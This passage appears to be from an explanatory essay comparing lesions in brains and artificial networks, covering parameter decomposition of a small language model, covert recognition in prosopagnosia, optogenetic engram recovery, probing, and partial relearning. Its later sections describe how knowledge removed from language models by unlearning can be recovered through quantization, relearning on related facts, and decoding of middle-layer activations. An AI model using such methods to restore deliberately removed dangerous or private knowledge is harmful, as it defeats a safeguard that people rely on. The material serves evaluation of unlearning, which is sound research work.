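The two components add up to the whole layer. When both inputs are 1, A produces 4 and 4, while B produces 0 and 0. When the inputs are 1 and −1, A produces zeros and B produces 2 and −2. A researcher could therefore ablate B for the first pair of inputs, or A for the second, without changing the output. But deleting any one of the four original weights would change the output for both pairs.

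Braun and colleagues looked for a way to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. They tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 units, so each unit had to contribute to several. The method found components that each computed one function.

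To check the components' roles, the researchers ablated half of them at random. The output usually changed little if the lesion spared the components responsible for the current input, but the error became much larger if it included them. Some components also did part of a second job, which was more common when the functions were spread over two layers.

### From toy networks to a language model

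In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a whole language model, though a very small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into about 10,000 active components, leaving out the matrices that convert words to numbers and back. Each component reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. On average, the model needed only 205 components, or about 2%, to process a token.

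A second network predicts which components the model needs at each token. Switching off any combination of the others, fully or partly, must be harmless. Without this requirement, the method could create a separate component for every text and switch off all the rest. The components would reproduce the model's answers perfectly but reveal nothing about how it works. The requirement also means that the cancelling weights *u* and *v* from earlier both count as necessary, because removing both is harmless but removing only one is not.

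The supposedly dispensable components can be removed in too many combinations to test them all, so an earlier version of the method tested random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary, a program that searches for the combination whose removal does the most harm, and trained the components to withstand it.

To check the result, the researchers ran the model with only the necessary components switched on. It predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8 to 12% of its training. With the other components partly switched off at random, it did as well as the original had after 27%. The researchers also repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many components available. The number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, which suggests that the method doesn't produce extra components just because more are available.

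The adversary gave a less favourable result, because it found combinations of supposedly dispensable components that are essential. The team used KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the adversary could move the model's predictions. The divergence reached 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320 steps, when the predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones.

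Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to the adversary may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 9,800 unused components each push a score up or down by 0.01. They nearly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 1. If an adversary removes all the components pushing down, about 4,900 pushing up remain, and their total is 49. No ordinary use of the model would produce that combination. The team doesn't know how much resistance is enough, but thinks its decomposition should have more.

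### What the components do

Some components correspond to recognisable functions. After the prompt "<u, v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.55. Removing either of two feed-forward components lowered this to 0.16 or 0.24, and removing both lowered it to 0.05. The model then favoured other closing symbols, such as ")", so it still predicted a closing symbol but could no longer choose the right one.

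The team also looked for the smallest set of components that could predict the bracket. Fourteen were enough when every other component was fully off, but the prediction failed completely when the adversary could switch the others partly on. A set of components can therefore be sufficient in one carefully chosen state of the network but not in others. Testing only the first state would have made the mechanism look much simpler than it is.

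Attention heads can be the wrong parts to ablate. Several heads in the second layer attended to recent words, and this behaviour depended largely on two other components that spanned all of those heads. Removing one head would therefore have removed only part of the mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand using one component, which was active mainly at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction the component wrote to, so that the model would complete these emoticons as the surprised face ":o". The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. For comparison, they trained small additions to the same weight matrix to make the same change. An addition trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit at a similar rate of success. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text, but not across the whole dataset.

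The team chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components devoted almost entirely to them. The behaviours the team traced in detail involve pronouns, brackets and attention, not recall of a fact like the capital of France. No one has tested whether a larger model has a separable component for such a fact.

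## Can knowledge survive when behaviour is lost?

A language model that can no longer name the capital of France after a lesion may have lost the fact (a storage failure), or it may still hold the fact but be unable to use it (an access failure). For example, if one layer retrieves "Paris" and a later layer copies it to the output, destroying either layer could produce the same wrong answer.

Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice proposed in the late 1970s that repeated testing could help distinguish the two failures. Suppose a patient understands 10 of 20 words on Monday. If she has lost the meanings of the other ten, she should fail on the same ten on Tuesday. If she knows all 20 but can reach each meaning only half the time, she should fail on about five of those ten again. If a cue helps her, such as the first sound of a name, that also suggests she still has the knowledge. But neither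 sign is conclusive. A partly lost memory may be just strong enough to retrieve one day and just too weak the next, and a cue may help because the memory is weak.

Recovery without retraining is better evidence that knowledge survived. The finches that couldn't practise regained much of their song, so the information must have remained somewhere in their brains. Recovery after retraining is harder to interpret because the training supplies the information again, although unusually fast relearning can also suggest that some of it survived.

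### Faces that patients respond to but can't identify

Prosopagnosia is an inability to recognise people by their faces, usually after damage towards the back and underside of the brain. Patients can still recognise family and friends by their voices or names. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* recounts that researchers in the 1980s found that some patients showed signs of recognising faces they had no feeling of knowing, which is called covert recognition. Familiar faces changed the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with slight sweating, and they learned true pairs of faces and names faster than false ones.

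*Brain Potentials Reflect Residual Face Processing in a Case of Prosopagnosia* (Bobes, Lopera and colleagues, 2004) describes FE, a man who had a head injury in 1983. When he woke from a two-week coma, he could not recognise his wife and children by sight. Fifteen years later, he recognised one of 50 family photographs and none of eight celebrities. Yet his skin response and his P300, an electrical brain wave, were both larger for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones. Both were also larger for people he had known better.

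When FE had to say which of two faces he recognised, he did no better than chance. When he chose the more trustworthy face, or went by a vague sense of familiarity, he picked the known person more often. But he showed no covert recognition in a test of links between faces and other information about people, and some patients show none in any test. Covert recognition is therefore not a single ability that every patient keeps.

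The failure of ordinary recognition may also be less complete than it looks. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Viewpoint*, collected scores from ten patients who had tried to pick the familiar face from pairs. The patients averaged 55.5%, and nine of them scored above the 50% expected by chance. The average was significantly above chance in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence is modest.

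Part of the problem is that the tests were short. In one, FE got 10 of 16 pairs right. He would have needed 12 to beat chance at the usual 5% level, and a patient whose true ability was 60% would reach 12 only about one time in six. A skin response measured over many faces may detect knowledge that a test of this length misses.

An earlier experiment by Greve and Bauer suggests that the result also depends on what the patient is asked. They showed a patient unfamiliar faces and later paired each one with a new face. He chose the earlier face on about 70% of trials when asked which he preferred, but on only 53% when asked which he had seen before. Stone and Valentine suggest that patients who score slightly above chance on familiarity may be choosing the face they like.

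### Covert recognition from one damaged network

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, showed that damage to face recognition itself could produce the results seen in covert recognition, without a separate system for it. Covert recognition may therefore not be the access failure it seems to be, in which the brain recognises the face normally but the result never reaches awareness.

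Their network had units for faces, names and information about people, such as their occupations, with hidden units between them. The researchers trained it to connect each person's face, name and other information, then damaged the visual part. The network became poor at identifying faces but still showed covert recognition in three kinds of task. It learned true pairs of faces and names more easily than false ones, it settled into a stable pattern faster for familiar faces, and a face affected how it classified a name.

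A simplified example shows how the last effect can arise. Suppose the network classifies someone as a politician when its "politician" unit reaches 1.0. One politician's face normally raises the unit to 1.2. After the lesion, the same face raises it only to 0.3, so the network no longer identifies the person's occupation.

Now suppose the network sees another politician's name, which raises the unit by 0.1 at each step:

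| Before the name appears | Starting activation | Steps needed to reach 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No face | 0 | 10 |
| Politician's face, after the lesion | 0.3 | 7 |

The damaged network responds to the face too weakly to produce an answer, but strongly enough to speed up its next one. Both tests measure the same damaged knowledge, but someone who measured only the speed would conclude that the network recognises politicians, while someone who asked it to classify the face would conclude that it does not.

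*Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for "Covert Recognition" in Prosopagnosia* gives a similar explanation for the faster learning of true names. A degraded memory of a face may be too weak for the patient to name the face, yet still help with relearning. Covert recognition therefore proves only that some knowledge survived. A partial storage failure can look like an access failure if one test is more sensitive than another.

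In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994), Farah used this case to question locality, her name for the common assumption that the undamaged parts of the mind continue to work as they did before the injury. In her network, the units for names and occupations were intact, but they behaved differently because they received weaker input from the visual part.

### Weak faces or weak links?

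*Understanding covert recognition*, by Burton, Young and colleagues, presents a rival model with the damage in a different place. Each known face has its own recognition unit, which activates a unit for the person's identity. Weakening the connections between these units reproduced the results of patient PH, whose ability to classify names was affected by faces he could not identify. The damaged network still stores what people look like but has difficulty activating their identities, so its deficit is closer to an access failure. As in Farah's model, the covert effects come from activation too weak for overt recognition.

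FE's results favour the second model. Bobes and colleagues reasoned that damage to early vision should slow the build-up of activity, so any covert response should begin late. FE's began at the normal time, and he did about as well as healthy people on tests of matching faces and judging age and expression. He therefore seems to have lost a process that comes after the early stages of face perception. But Stone and Valentine note that an early brain response to faces was unusually large in FE, which may mean those stages weren't entirely normal. Other patients clearly have trouble perceiving faces, so both models could be right about different people.

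Neither model reproduces everything patients can do. According to Stone and Valentine, the network in Farah's simulations settled about equally fast for familiar and unfamiliar faces at some levels of damage where other covert effects remained. Burton's model cannot use activation below the familiarity threshold to make a decision, so it chooses at random between two faces that are both below the threshold. If patients really score about 55% on this choice, both models need changing.

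In *Simulation and explanation*, Burton and Young also disagree with Farah's side about provoked overt recognition, in which a patient suddenly recognises a face under special conditions, such as after seeing several related people. One possible explanation is that the patient recognises a face when its identity unit reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 and the face raises the unit to 0.7, three related people who each add 0.1 are enough for recognition. The two sides also disagree about which findings a model should explain and how much it matters that each face is represented by a pattern over many units.

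A third account, described in *Unconscious knowledge*, proposes that visual information can reach the brain's emotional systems along a separate upper pathway when injury has damaged the lower one. People with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes provide some support, because they can recognise a face without the usual skin response. Together with prosopagnosia, this makes a double dissociation, but it doesn't require two stores of faces. The frontal damage may have impaired the emotional reaction that normally follows recognition, and FE's brain responses could have come from emotional or social processing of a single recognition system's output.

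### Priming without memory of the event

People with amnesia, such as H.M., can also show the effects of an experience they don't remember. Psychologists call this priming when the experience makes a later response faster, more accurate or more likely.

In 1984 Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler had people with amnesia read a list of words, then showed them the first three letters of each word in two tests that differed only in their instructions. When asked for the first word that came to mind, the patients produced words from the list about as often as healthy people did, but they did worse than healthy people when asked to use the letters to recall the list.

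The patients knew those words before their injuries, so the list may only have made old knowledge easier to use. *Preserved Priming of Novel Objects in Patients with Memory Disorders* describes a test with drawings of objects that nobody had seen before. The patients judged studied objects more accurately than new ones, and studying helped them as much as it helped matched healthy people and students. Their brains must have stored something new about the shapes, even though the patients were worse than healthy people at recognising which objects they had studied.

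This priming is still not good evidence of an access failure. The researchers attribute it to a perceptual system that stores the structure of objects but not their meaning. If they are right, the patients' memory for shapes was intact, but their memory of having seen the objects may never have formed properly. To show that a memory is inaccessible, researchers need evidence that its own content survives, rather than some other trace of the same event.

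### Memories that light brings back

The German scholar Richard Semon proposed in 1904 that an experience leaves a lasting trace in certain neurons, and that reactivating the trace brings the memory back. He called the trace an engram. *United states of amnesia* explains that for a long time researchers had to study engrams indirectly, for example by disrupting a brain region or biological process and looking for amnesia.

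Researchers can now mark the neurons that are active while a mouse learns. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes the usual method, which relies on a gene that switches on in active neurons. In genetically altered mice, this gene makes the neurons produce a protein that lets blue light activate them. The drug doxycycline prevents the marking until researchers withdraw it just before the lesson. Mice normally freeze when they are afraid, and shining light on neurons marked during a frightening experience makes them freeze even in a safe cage.

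Ryan and colleagues (2015) used this method to look for memories that amnesia seemed to have erased. They gave mice electric shocks in a cage, then injected them with a drug that normally disrupts lasting memory by blocking protein production. The next day, these mice froze much less in that cage than untreated mice did. But they froze in a different cage when the researchers shone light on the marked neurons in their hippocampus.

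The marked neurons had lost the extra synaptic strength that learning normally produces, but they were still more likely to connect to other marked neurons than to unmarked ones. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that stronger synapses are needed to retrieve it naturally.

In 2017 Roy and colleagues found that light still triggered recall eight days after learning. They then raised the level of a protein that makes neurons grow more spines, the small protrusions where many synapses form. Afterwards, the original cage could again trigger the memory without light. This recovery is stronger evidence that the memory had survived than freezing under light is, because the mice had to respond to the right place and the treatment contained no information about that place.

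*Optogenetics* describes similar work in a mouse model of early Alzheimer's disease. Shining light on the marked neurons restored a memory that the mice could not otherwise retrieve. When researchers used light to strengthen these neurons' incoming connections, the neurons regained spines and the animals' long-term memory recovered.

Light can also bring back memories from infancy that mice normally forget as they grow up. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, 17-day-old mice received shocks in one cage. At 63 days, they spent 12 minutes in another cage while researchers switched the light on or off every three minutes. The mice froze more with the light on. Mice that had visited the first cage without being shocked had about as many marked neurons, but light did not make them freeze. Shining light on these neurons is therefore not enough to cause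 fear without the earlier shocks.

### What the light may have done

Light activates many marked neurons at once, which is unlike normal recall. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* warns that stimulation also changes the excitability of unmarked neurons in the same region, so an improvement in memory may not come from the marked neurons alone. The same light had no effect on the unshocked mice, which partly answers this objection but doesn't show which neurons carried the memory in the shocked ones.

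Freezing is also a crude measure of memory, because a mouse may feel afraid without recalling where it was or what happened. And light can help create false memories. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, describe experiments that activate the neurons marked in one place while the animal receives a shock somewhere else. The animal then fears the first place, although nothing bad happened there. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that this worked in one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, but not in another, CA1. Ryan's mice received no shocks during the light test, so they can't have learned the fear then.

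*Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* accepts that the memory survives but disputes Ryan's explanation of why it was hard to retrieve. Giving an animal the protein-blocking drug again just before a test can restore its memory, which is difficult to explain if retrieval depends on proteins made after learning. The animal may remember best when it is in the same bodily state as when the memory formed. Reminders, such as a return to the training surroundings, can also restore memories after amnesia. These findings also support the view that the memories were inaccessible rather than lost, provided that the reminder doesn't teach the animal again.

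Another objection in the same paper is that it is unclear how the neurons could have been marked if the drug prevented them from making proteins. This seems weaker, since light could not have produced a specific response unless enough of the neurons had made the light-sensitive protein.

Farah's network suggests another difficulty, which is that a natural cue may fail simply because the remaining trace needs stronger stimulation. Roy and colleagues' finding that weaker light caused less freezing supports this possibility. Learning had produced the lost synaptic strength, so whether its loss counts as losing part of the memory or losing access to it depends partly on which connections one regards as storage.

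### Reading information that a network doesn't express

Researchers can look for surviving information in an artificial network without stimulating it. They record the network's activations for many inputs and train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict something from those activations, such as whether a statement is true. Training the probe does not change the network's weights. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant and outputs "yes" if the total is positive.

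Suppose two units have activations of 2 and 1 for a true statement, and 1 and 2 for a false one. The intact network subtracts the second from the first. A lesion changes the sign of one weight, so that the network adds them instead:

| Statement | Activations | Intact output | Damaged output | Probe (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| False | 1 and 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

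The damaged network gives the same output for both statements, but the probe still separates them perfectly. In this case the lesion caused an access failure.

The probe would do equally well on an undamaged network that had always added the two activations and never used their difference. Decodable information may be a by-product of some other calculation. An experimenter can test whether a network uses the information by removing it and watching the output. Setting both activations to 1.5 removes the difference. The intact network's output then becomes 0 for both statements, while the damaged network's output stays at 3.

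Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied this test to BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They removed information about grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from its activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How accurately a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it mattered, just as a unit's selectivity or a brain area's activity is a poor guide to the effect of losing it.

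A probe can also succeed by memorising the answers, for example if researchers train and test it on the capitals of the same 50 countries. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in which the probe also has to learn random labels. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success may come from memorisation, so the 90% is weak evidence that the network holds the knowledge. Researchers can also guard against memorisation by testing the probe on facts that were not in its training set.

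A model's claim to know something is even weaker evidence that the knowledge survives. Some lesioned models in the aphasia studies said they knew the story of Cinderella when they could no longer tell it, but a network can produce a familiar phrase like "I know it" without having kept the story.

### Facts that survive removal

Engineers sometimes try to make a language model forget private or dangerous information, a process called unlearning. Early attempts often suppressed an answer without erasing it. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal edited facts out of a 6-billion-parameter model and then tried to recover them, partly by converting the activations of its middle layers into words. Their attacks recovered the deleted answer in up to 38% of cases. They counted an attack as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short list of candidates.

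Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, recovered knowledge that language models had been trained to forget, without probes or further training. They used quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, models still showed 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Rounding the weights to 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, raised this to 83%.

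This happens because these methods change the weights very little. If the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, rounding turns both numbers into 0.3 and erases the change. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten facts, so most of what was needed to produce them must still have been in the weights. This rules out a complete storage failure more firmly than a probe could, because the model itself produces the answers.

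In rare cases a brain lesion improves performance, as the second injury did in Sprague's cats. Random damage can sometimes raise a language model's score in a similar way, by exposing a hidden ability.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that many unlearning methods train a model to give incorrect or irrelevant information about a person, which adds new knowledge without targeting the stored fact. The model may then answer an open question wrongly but still favour the correct answer when choosing from a list. The researchers therefore tested whether a model was as uncertain about the listed options as it would be if it were guessing. They also trained models to spread their probabilities evenly over the options, and these models came close to guessing while refusing more than 90% of direct questions about the person. Near-random choices are better evidence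 of forgetting than refusals are, though a model could also learn to choose this way while retaining the fact.

Unlearning can also change a model's behaviour in a recognisable way. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), Chen, Pal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a model's answers whether it had undergone unlearning. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time when the prompts concerned the removed subject. It could succeed whether or not the model still held the facts, so its accuracy does not show whether the knowledge survived.

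## Does relearning a part bring back the rest?

To check whether retraining has recovered old knowledge or taught it again, researchers can retrain a damaged network on only some of what it lost and test it on the rest. If the other items improve too, the retraining examples can't have supplied their answers directly. Psychologists have tried the same test with people who have partly forgotten something, and engineers now use it to check whether a language model still holds facts they tried to remove.

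### Faster the second time

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 that relearning can reveal memories that recall misses. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and learned the same lists again. His measure was the saving:

saving = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

If a list takes 20 readings to learn and 12 to relearn, the saving is 40%. Ebbinghaus saved about a third of the work when he relearned lists after a day, and about a fifth after a month.

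*Reward-enhanced encoding improves relearning of forgotten associations* tested how well people relearned where pictures belonged after first learning the locations, sometimes with the prospect of a reward. The researchers analysed only the locations that people later got wrong. People relearned these better if they had first learned them for a reward, although nobody was paid the second time. Something from the first session must have survived, but renewed motivation may have contributed to the improvement along with a trace of the location.

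Measuring savings requires a control, because people also get better at learning lists in general. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* describes an attempt to relearn a list of words after 67 years, with half in the original order and half scrambled. Over the 15 trials, the average was 2.9 correct words for the half in the original order and 1.6 for the scrambled half. Both halves had been learned equally long ago, so the difference suggests that some memory of the order survived, but the authors don't claim the result is reliable.

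### Eighteen words out of twenty

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski found in 1986 that a damaged network could also recover items left out of its retraining. They used a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. It had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning. The network learned 20 three-letter words, and the researchers had assigned each a random meaning, so one word's meaning gave no clue to another's.

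Adding random noise to the connections of the network's intermediate units reduced its accuracy from over 99% to about 64%. The network then relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them from a similar level of accuracy. Ebbinghaus called this kind of faster relearning "savings".

In another test, Hinton and Sejnowski left two of the 20 words out of the retraining. The error rate on those two words still fell from about 30% to 17%. They took this as a sign that the network stored each word across many shared weights. If each word had its own weights, practising the other 18 could not have improved these two. Two words are weak evidence, but a larger experiment soon found the same effect.

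### Refocusing a blurred memory

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Hinton and Plaut trained a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs to link 100 random patterns of ten binary digits to 100 others. After 1,300 passes, it had learned every pair perfectly. They then trained it on five new pairs for 400 passes without rehearsing the old ones, and this disturbed its memory of the old pairs.

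Next, the researchers retrained the network on 50 of the original 100 pairs. Early on, it improved almost as much on the other 50 as on the ones used for retraining. This happened even when they retrained it on only ten pairs and tested it on the other 90.

They compared the effect to correcting a badly focused camera. If you have a sharp photograph and a blurred one of the same scene, you can work out the correction that turns the blurred one into the sharp one. The same correction will sharpen other pictures taken with that camera. In the network, a few old pairs are enough to estimate much of the weight change that is spoiling all the others.

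Hinton and Plaut also gave each connection two weights, which the network added together. One changed slowly and held lasting knowledge, while the other changed quickly and decayed towards zero by 1% after each update. Practising a few old pairs could alter the fast weights enough to cancel the recent learning for a while. When the fast weights decayed, the newer memories returned. Unpractised pairs also recover in networks with ordinary weights.

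### Why practising one item helps another

A single unit with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it simply adds up its weighted inputs and has learned two items perfectly. Item A has inputs of 1 and 0, and item B has inputs of 0.6 and 0.8. Damage then changes the weights by 2 and 1. The error on each item is the change in its output:

- Item A: (2 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 2
- Item B: (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2

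Relearning A corrects only the first weight, since A doesn't use the second. The error on B falls from 2 to 0.8, although the unit was not retrained on B.

The damage could also have changed the weights by 2 and −1. The error on B would then start at 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Relearning A would remove the 1.2 and leave an error of −0.8, which is larger in size. But averaged over the two cases, the squared error on B falls from 2.08 to 0.64. When the damage is random, relearning A is more likely to help B than to harm it, and the help is larger than the harm. Hinton and Plaut show with a geometrical argument that the likelihood of help does not depend on how severe the damage is.

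The same reasoning works for a unit with *n* weights. Damage adds a random vector *v* to the weights, so the error on an item with inputs *x* is *v* · *x*, the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the matching input. Each step of retraining changes the weights only in the directions of the practised inputs. If the network relearns *k* items with independent inputs, it removes the part of *v* that lies in the *k* dimensions those inputs span and leaves the rest of *v* unchanged.

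A random vector has on average a fraction *k*/*n* of its squared length in any *k* of its *n* dimensions. For other items whose inputs point in random directions, the expected squared error is proportional to the squared length of *v*, so

expected squared error after = (1 − *k*/*n*) × expected squared error before

With 100 weights and 20 relearned items, the error on the other items falls by 20%, averaged over random items. An item whose inputs don't overlap with the practised ones does not improve, because relearning does not change the part of *v* that affects it.

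Stone and Jupp (2007) proved this result in *Free-Lunch Learning* and calculated how often relearning helps. In a network with two weights, relearning one item improves the other 68% of the time. In a network with 100 weights and 100 items, relearning 50 items has at least a 90% chance of improving the other 50 overall, according to their formula. They assumed the network has at least as many weights as items, so it can learn them all perfectly.

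Relearning some items restores the others less when a network has spare weights. Relearning 90 items lowers the error on the rest by 90% in a unit with 100 weights, but by only 9% in a unit with 1,000, because much more of the damage lies in directions that relearning those items doesn't correct. Stone and Jupp suggest that the brain's removal of inactive synapses might help memories recover for this reason. Their model is linear, and they acknowledge that the results may not apply to some nonlinear networks.

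Hinton and Plaut's own calculation gives a much higher figure because it concerns the start of retraining. They calculated that, when inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, practising 50 of 100 items should at first improve an unpractised item 94% as fast as a practised one. Any two random patterns of this kind overlap a good deal, because about a quarter of the inputs are on in both. When inputs can be negative as well as positive, random patterns overlap much less, and practising one item helps another less as the network grows. The benefit also shrinks as retraining continues, because retraining corrects the shared errors first.

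### When relearning makes the rest worse

Whether relearning some items helps the others depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp had assumed that the weights drift in random directions. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), they proved that if the weights instead decay towards zero, relearning some items worsens performance on the others on average.

Take the same two items again, with a correct output of 1 for A and either 1 or −1 for B. After both weights have shrunk by half, every output is half its proper size:

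| Correct output for B | Original weights | After decay | After relearning A | Error on B before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.25 | 0.5, then 0.2 |
| −1 | 1 and −2 | 0.5 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0.5, then 0.8 |

The average squared error on B rises from 0.25 to 0.34. Decay had left the two weights in the right proportion, but relearning A restored only one of them to full strength. In Stone and Jupp's simulations with 100 weights, the harm grew with the amount of decay.

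Nobody knows which kind of forgetting is more common in the brain. Stone and Jupp speculate that evolution may have favoured random drift because, after drift, relearning one memory can help restore others. But they also point out that drift tends to make connections stronger overall, which uses more energy.

The learning rule also matters. The networks described so far learn by reducing their errors, so they don't change what already works. Some models of human memory instead add a copy of each item to a common store. Suppose the cue for item B brings back B with a strength of 1, along with 0.3 of item A because the two cues are similar. Studying A again adds another 0.3 of A but no more of B, so B becomes harder to pick out. Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, tested four models that store items separately in this way and concluded that they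 predict relearning some items will harm recall of the rest, the opposite of what error-reducing networks predict. Experiments on people should therefore be able to distinguish the two kinds of model.

### A scrambled keyboard

James Stone, Nicola Hunkin and Angela Hornby tested this in 2001. They had people learn the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After partly forgetting the layout, the people relearned some of the positions and then did better on the others too. A comparison group learned new positions instead and recovered less.

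The comparison matters because learning almost anything can help a little. Practice gets people used to the task again, and even in Stone and Jupp's networks, learning new items can sometimes reduce the error on old ones. Stone and Jupp proved that, on average, learning new items helps no more than relearning old ones.

Other experiments have found the opposite. A new study by Atkins broadly supported the models predicting harm. Showing people part of a list they have learned can also make them worse at recalling the rest, a well-known effect called part-set cueing inhibition. According to Stone and Jupp's 2008 paper, seeing some words from a learned row helped people recall the others when the words shown were in their original places, but not when they were elsewhere. That would fit the keyboard result, where each letter kept its position, but Stone and Jupp's networks have nothing that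 corresponds to a position on a keyboard.

*Part-list reexposure and release of retrieval inhibition* suggests another reason for caution. In its experiments, people were told to forget a list of words and later saw some of them again. Seeing at least half of the list reduced the forgetting, while seeing a quarter did not. But only the words that people saw again seemed to benefit. An average over the whole list would have made it look as if seeing those words had brought back the others.

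Hinton and Plaut had foreseen some of these difficulties. They warned that well-trained networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, so relearning some items would do little to restore the others. Even if practice strengthened the other memories, the practised answers might come to mind first and block them. The human evidence therefore doesn't settle whether people recover unpractised memories as these networks do, and a failure to find the effect would not show that the memories are stored separately.

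### Penguins before robins

Therapy for aphasia can cover only a small part of a person's vocabulary, so it would be very useful if practising a few words restored many others. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (1992), Plaut began to work out what relearning in networks implies for rehabilitation, and he published a fuller study in 1996. He damaged a network much like Hinton and Shallice's, which mapped written words to their meanings, then retrained it on some of the words and tested it on the others. Retraining improved the other words more when the damage was near the units for meaning than when it was near the units for letters. Words with similar meanings need similar corrections near the meaning units, so relearning some of them helps the others. Corrections near the letter units transfer less because words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings.

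Plaut then asked which words a therapist should choose. In his network, retraining on atypical members of a category improved untrained words more than retraining on typical ones, such as "robin" for birds, though one might expect the reverse.

A unit with three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose two atypical items have inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and a typical item has the average of those inputs, (1, 0.5, 0.5). If the errors on the atypical items after some damage are 3 and −1, the error on the typical item is their average, 1.

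| | First atypical item | Second atypical item | Typical item |
|---|---|---|---|
| After damage | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| After relearning the typical item | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| After relearning both atypical items | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relearning the typical item corrects only what the three items have in common, while relearning the two atypical items also corrects the typical one, because its inputs lie between theirs. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the second case involves practising two items instead of one, but a second typical item with nearly the same inputs would add little new information.

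Swathi Kiran and Cynthia Thompson tested the prediction in 2003 with four people who had fluent aphasia. They taught the names of birds and vegetables through naming practice and exercises about each item's features. Practising atypical examples also improved people's naming of untrained typical ones, but practising typical examples did not improve their naming of atypical ones.

The result agrees with the network, but the therapy may have worked in a different way. It taught features that many birds share, and patients may have used those features to find other names rather than recovering damaged associations. Later work has been mixed. Kiran reported similar benefits with categories such as furniture and clothing in 2008, but Julie Wambaugh and colleagues found little spread to untrained words in 2013. Most of these studies treated only a few people, so they can't show how often the strategy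 works or which patients it suits.

### Other facts return to language models

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used partial relearning to test language models that had undergone unlearning. They retrained the models on some of the removed facts and asked them about others. One set of questions was about the years of historical events. Knowing the year of one event shouldn't reveal the year of an unrelated one, so a correct answer has to come from somewhere other than the retraining examples.

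The retrained models regained 88% of their accuracy before unlearning on facts they had learned in their original training but had not practised during retraining. A model that had scored 80% on a four-choice test before unlearning would now score about 70%, compared with 25% from guessing. The unlearning methods had mostly made the facts harder to retrieve.

Recovery of the unpractised facts is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model itself produces the answers. But retraining has changed the model's weights, so researchers still have to rule out that it learned something besides the practised facts.

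### What would a model learn anyway?

*Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) distinguishes recovery, which depends on what a network originally learned, from generalisation, which doesn't. A model retrained on several countries whose largest city is also the capital may answer correctly about another country by generalising, even if it has lost that fact. A test of recovery must therefore use questions that can't be answered from the retrained facts.

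Retraining can also raise a model's scores by changing how it responds to questions in general. A model that learned to refuse questions or choose wrong options during unlearning may stop doing so. Retraining it on unrelated questions in the same format would show how much of the gain comes from this change, much as the comparison group did in the keyboard experiment. But if the model then answers correctly, the facts must have survived unlearning, because practice with the format can't supply them.

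The most informative control is a model that never learned the facts and receives the same retraining. Suppose the results on four-choice questions about unpractised facts were:

| | Before retraining | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model after unlearning | 30% | 70% |
| Model that never learned the facts | 27% | 33% |

The second model gained six points from guessing better or getting used to the questions. The first gained 40 points, so about 34 of them would be due to surviving knowledge.

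Such a control takes a lot of compute for a large language model, because researchers have to train another one from scratch without the facts. They can use less compute by inventing facts, such as random birthdays for made-up people, and teaching them to an existing model. The model from before this extra training then serves as the control. But Deeb and Roger found that facts taught in a late extra phase of training could be easier to remove permanently than facts from the original training, so a method that passes a test with invented birthdays may still leave older knowledge in place.

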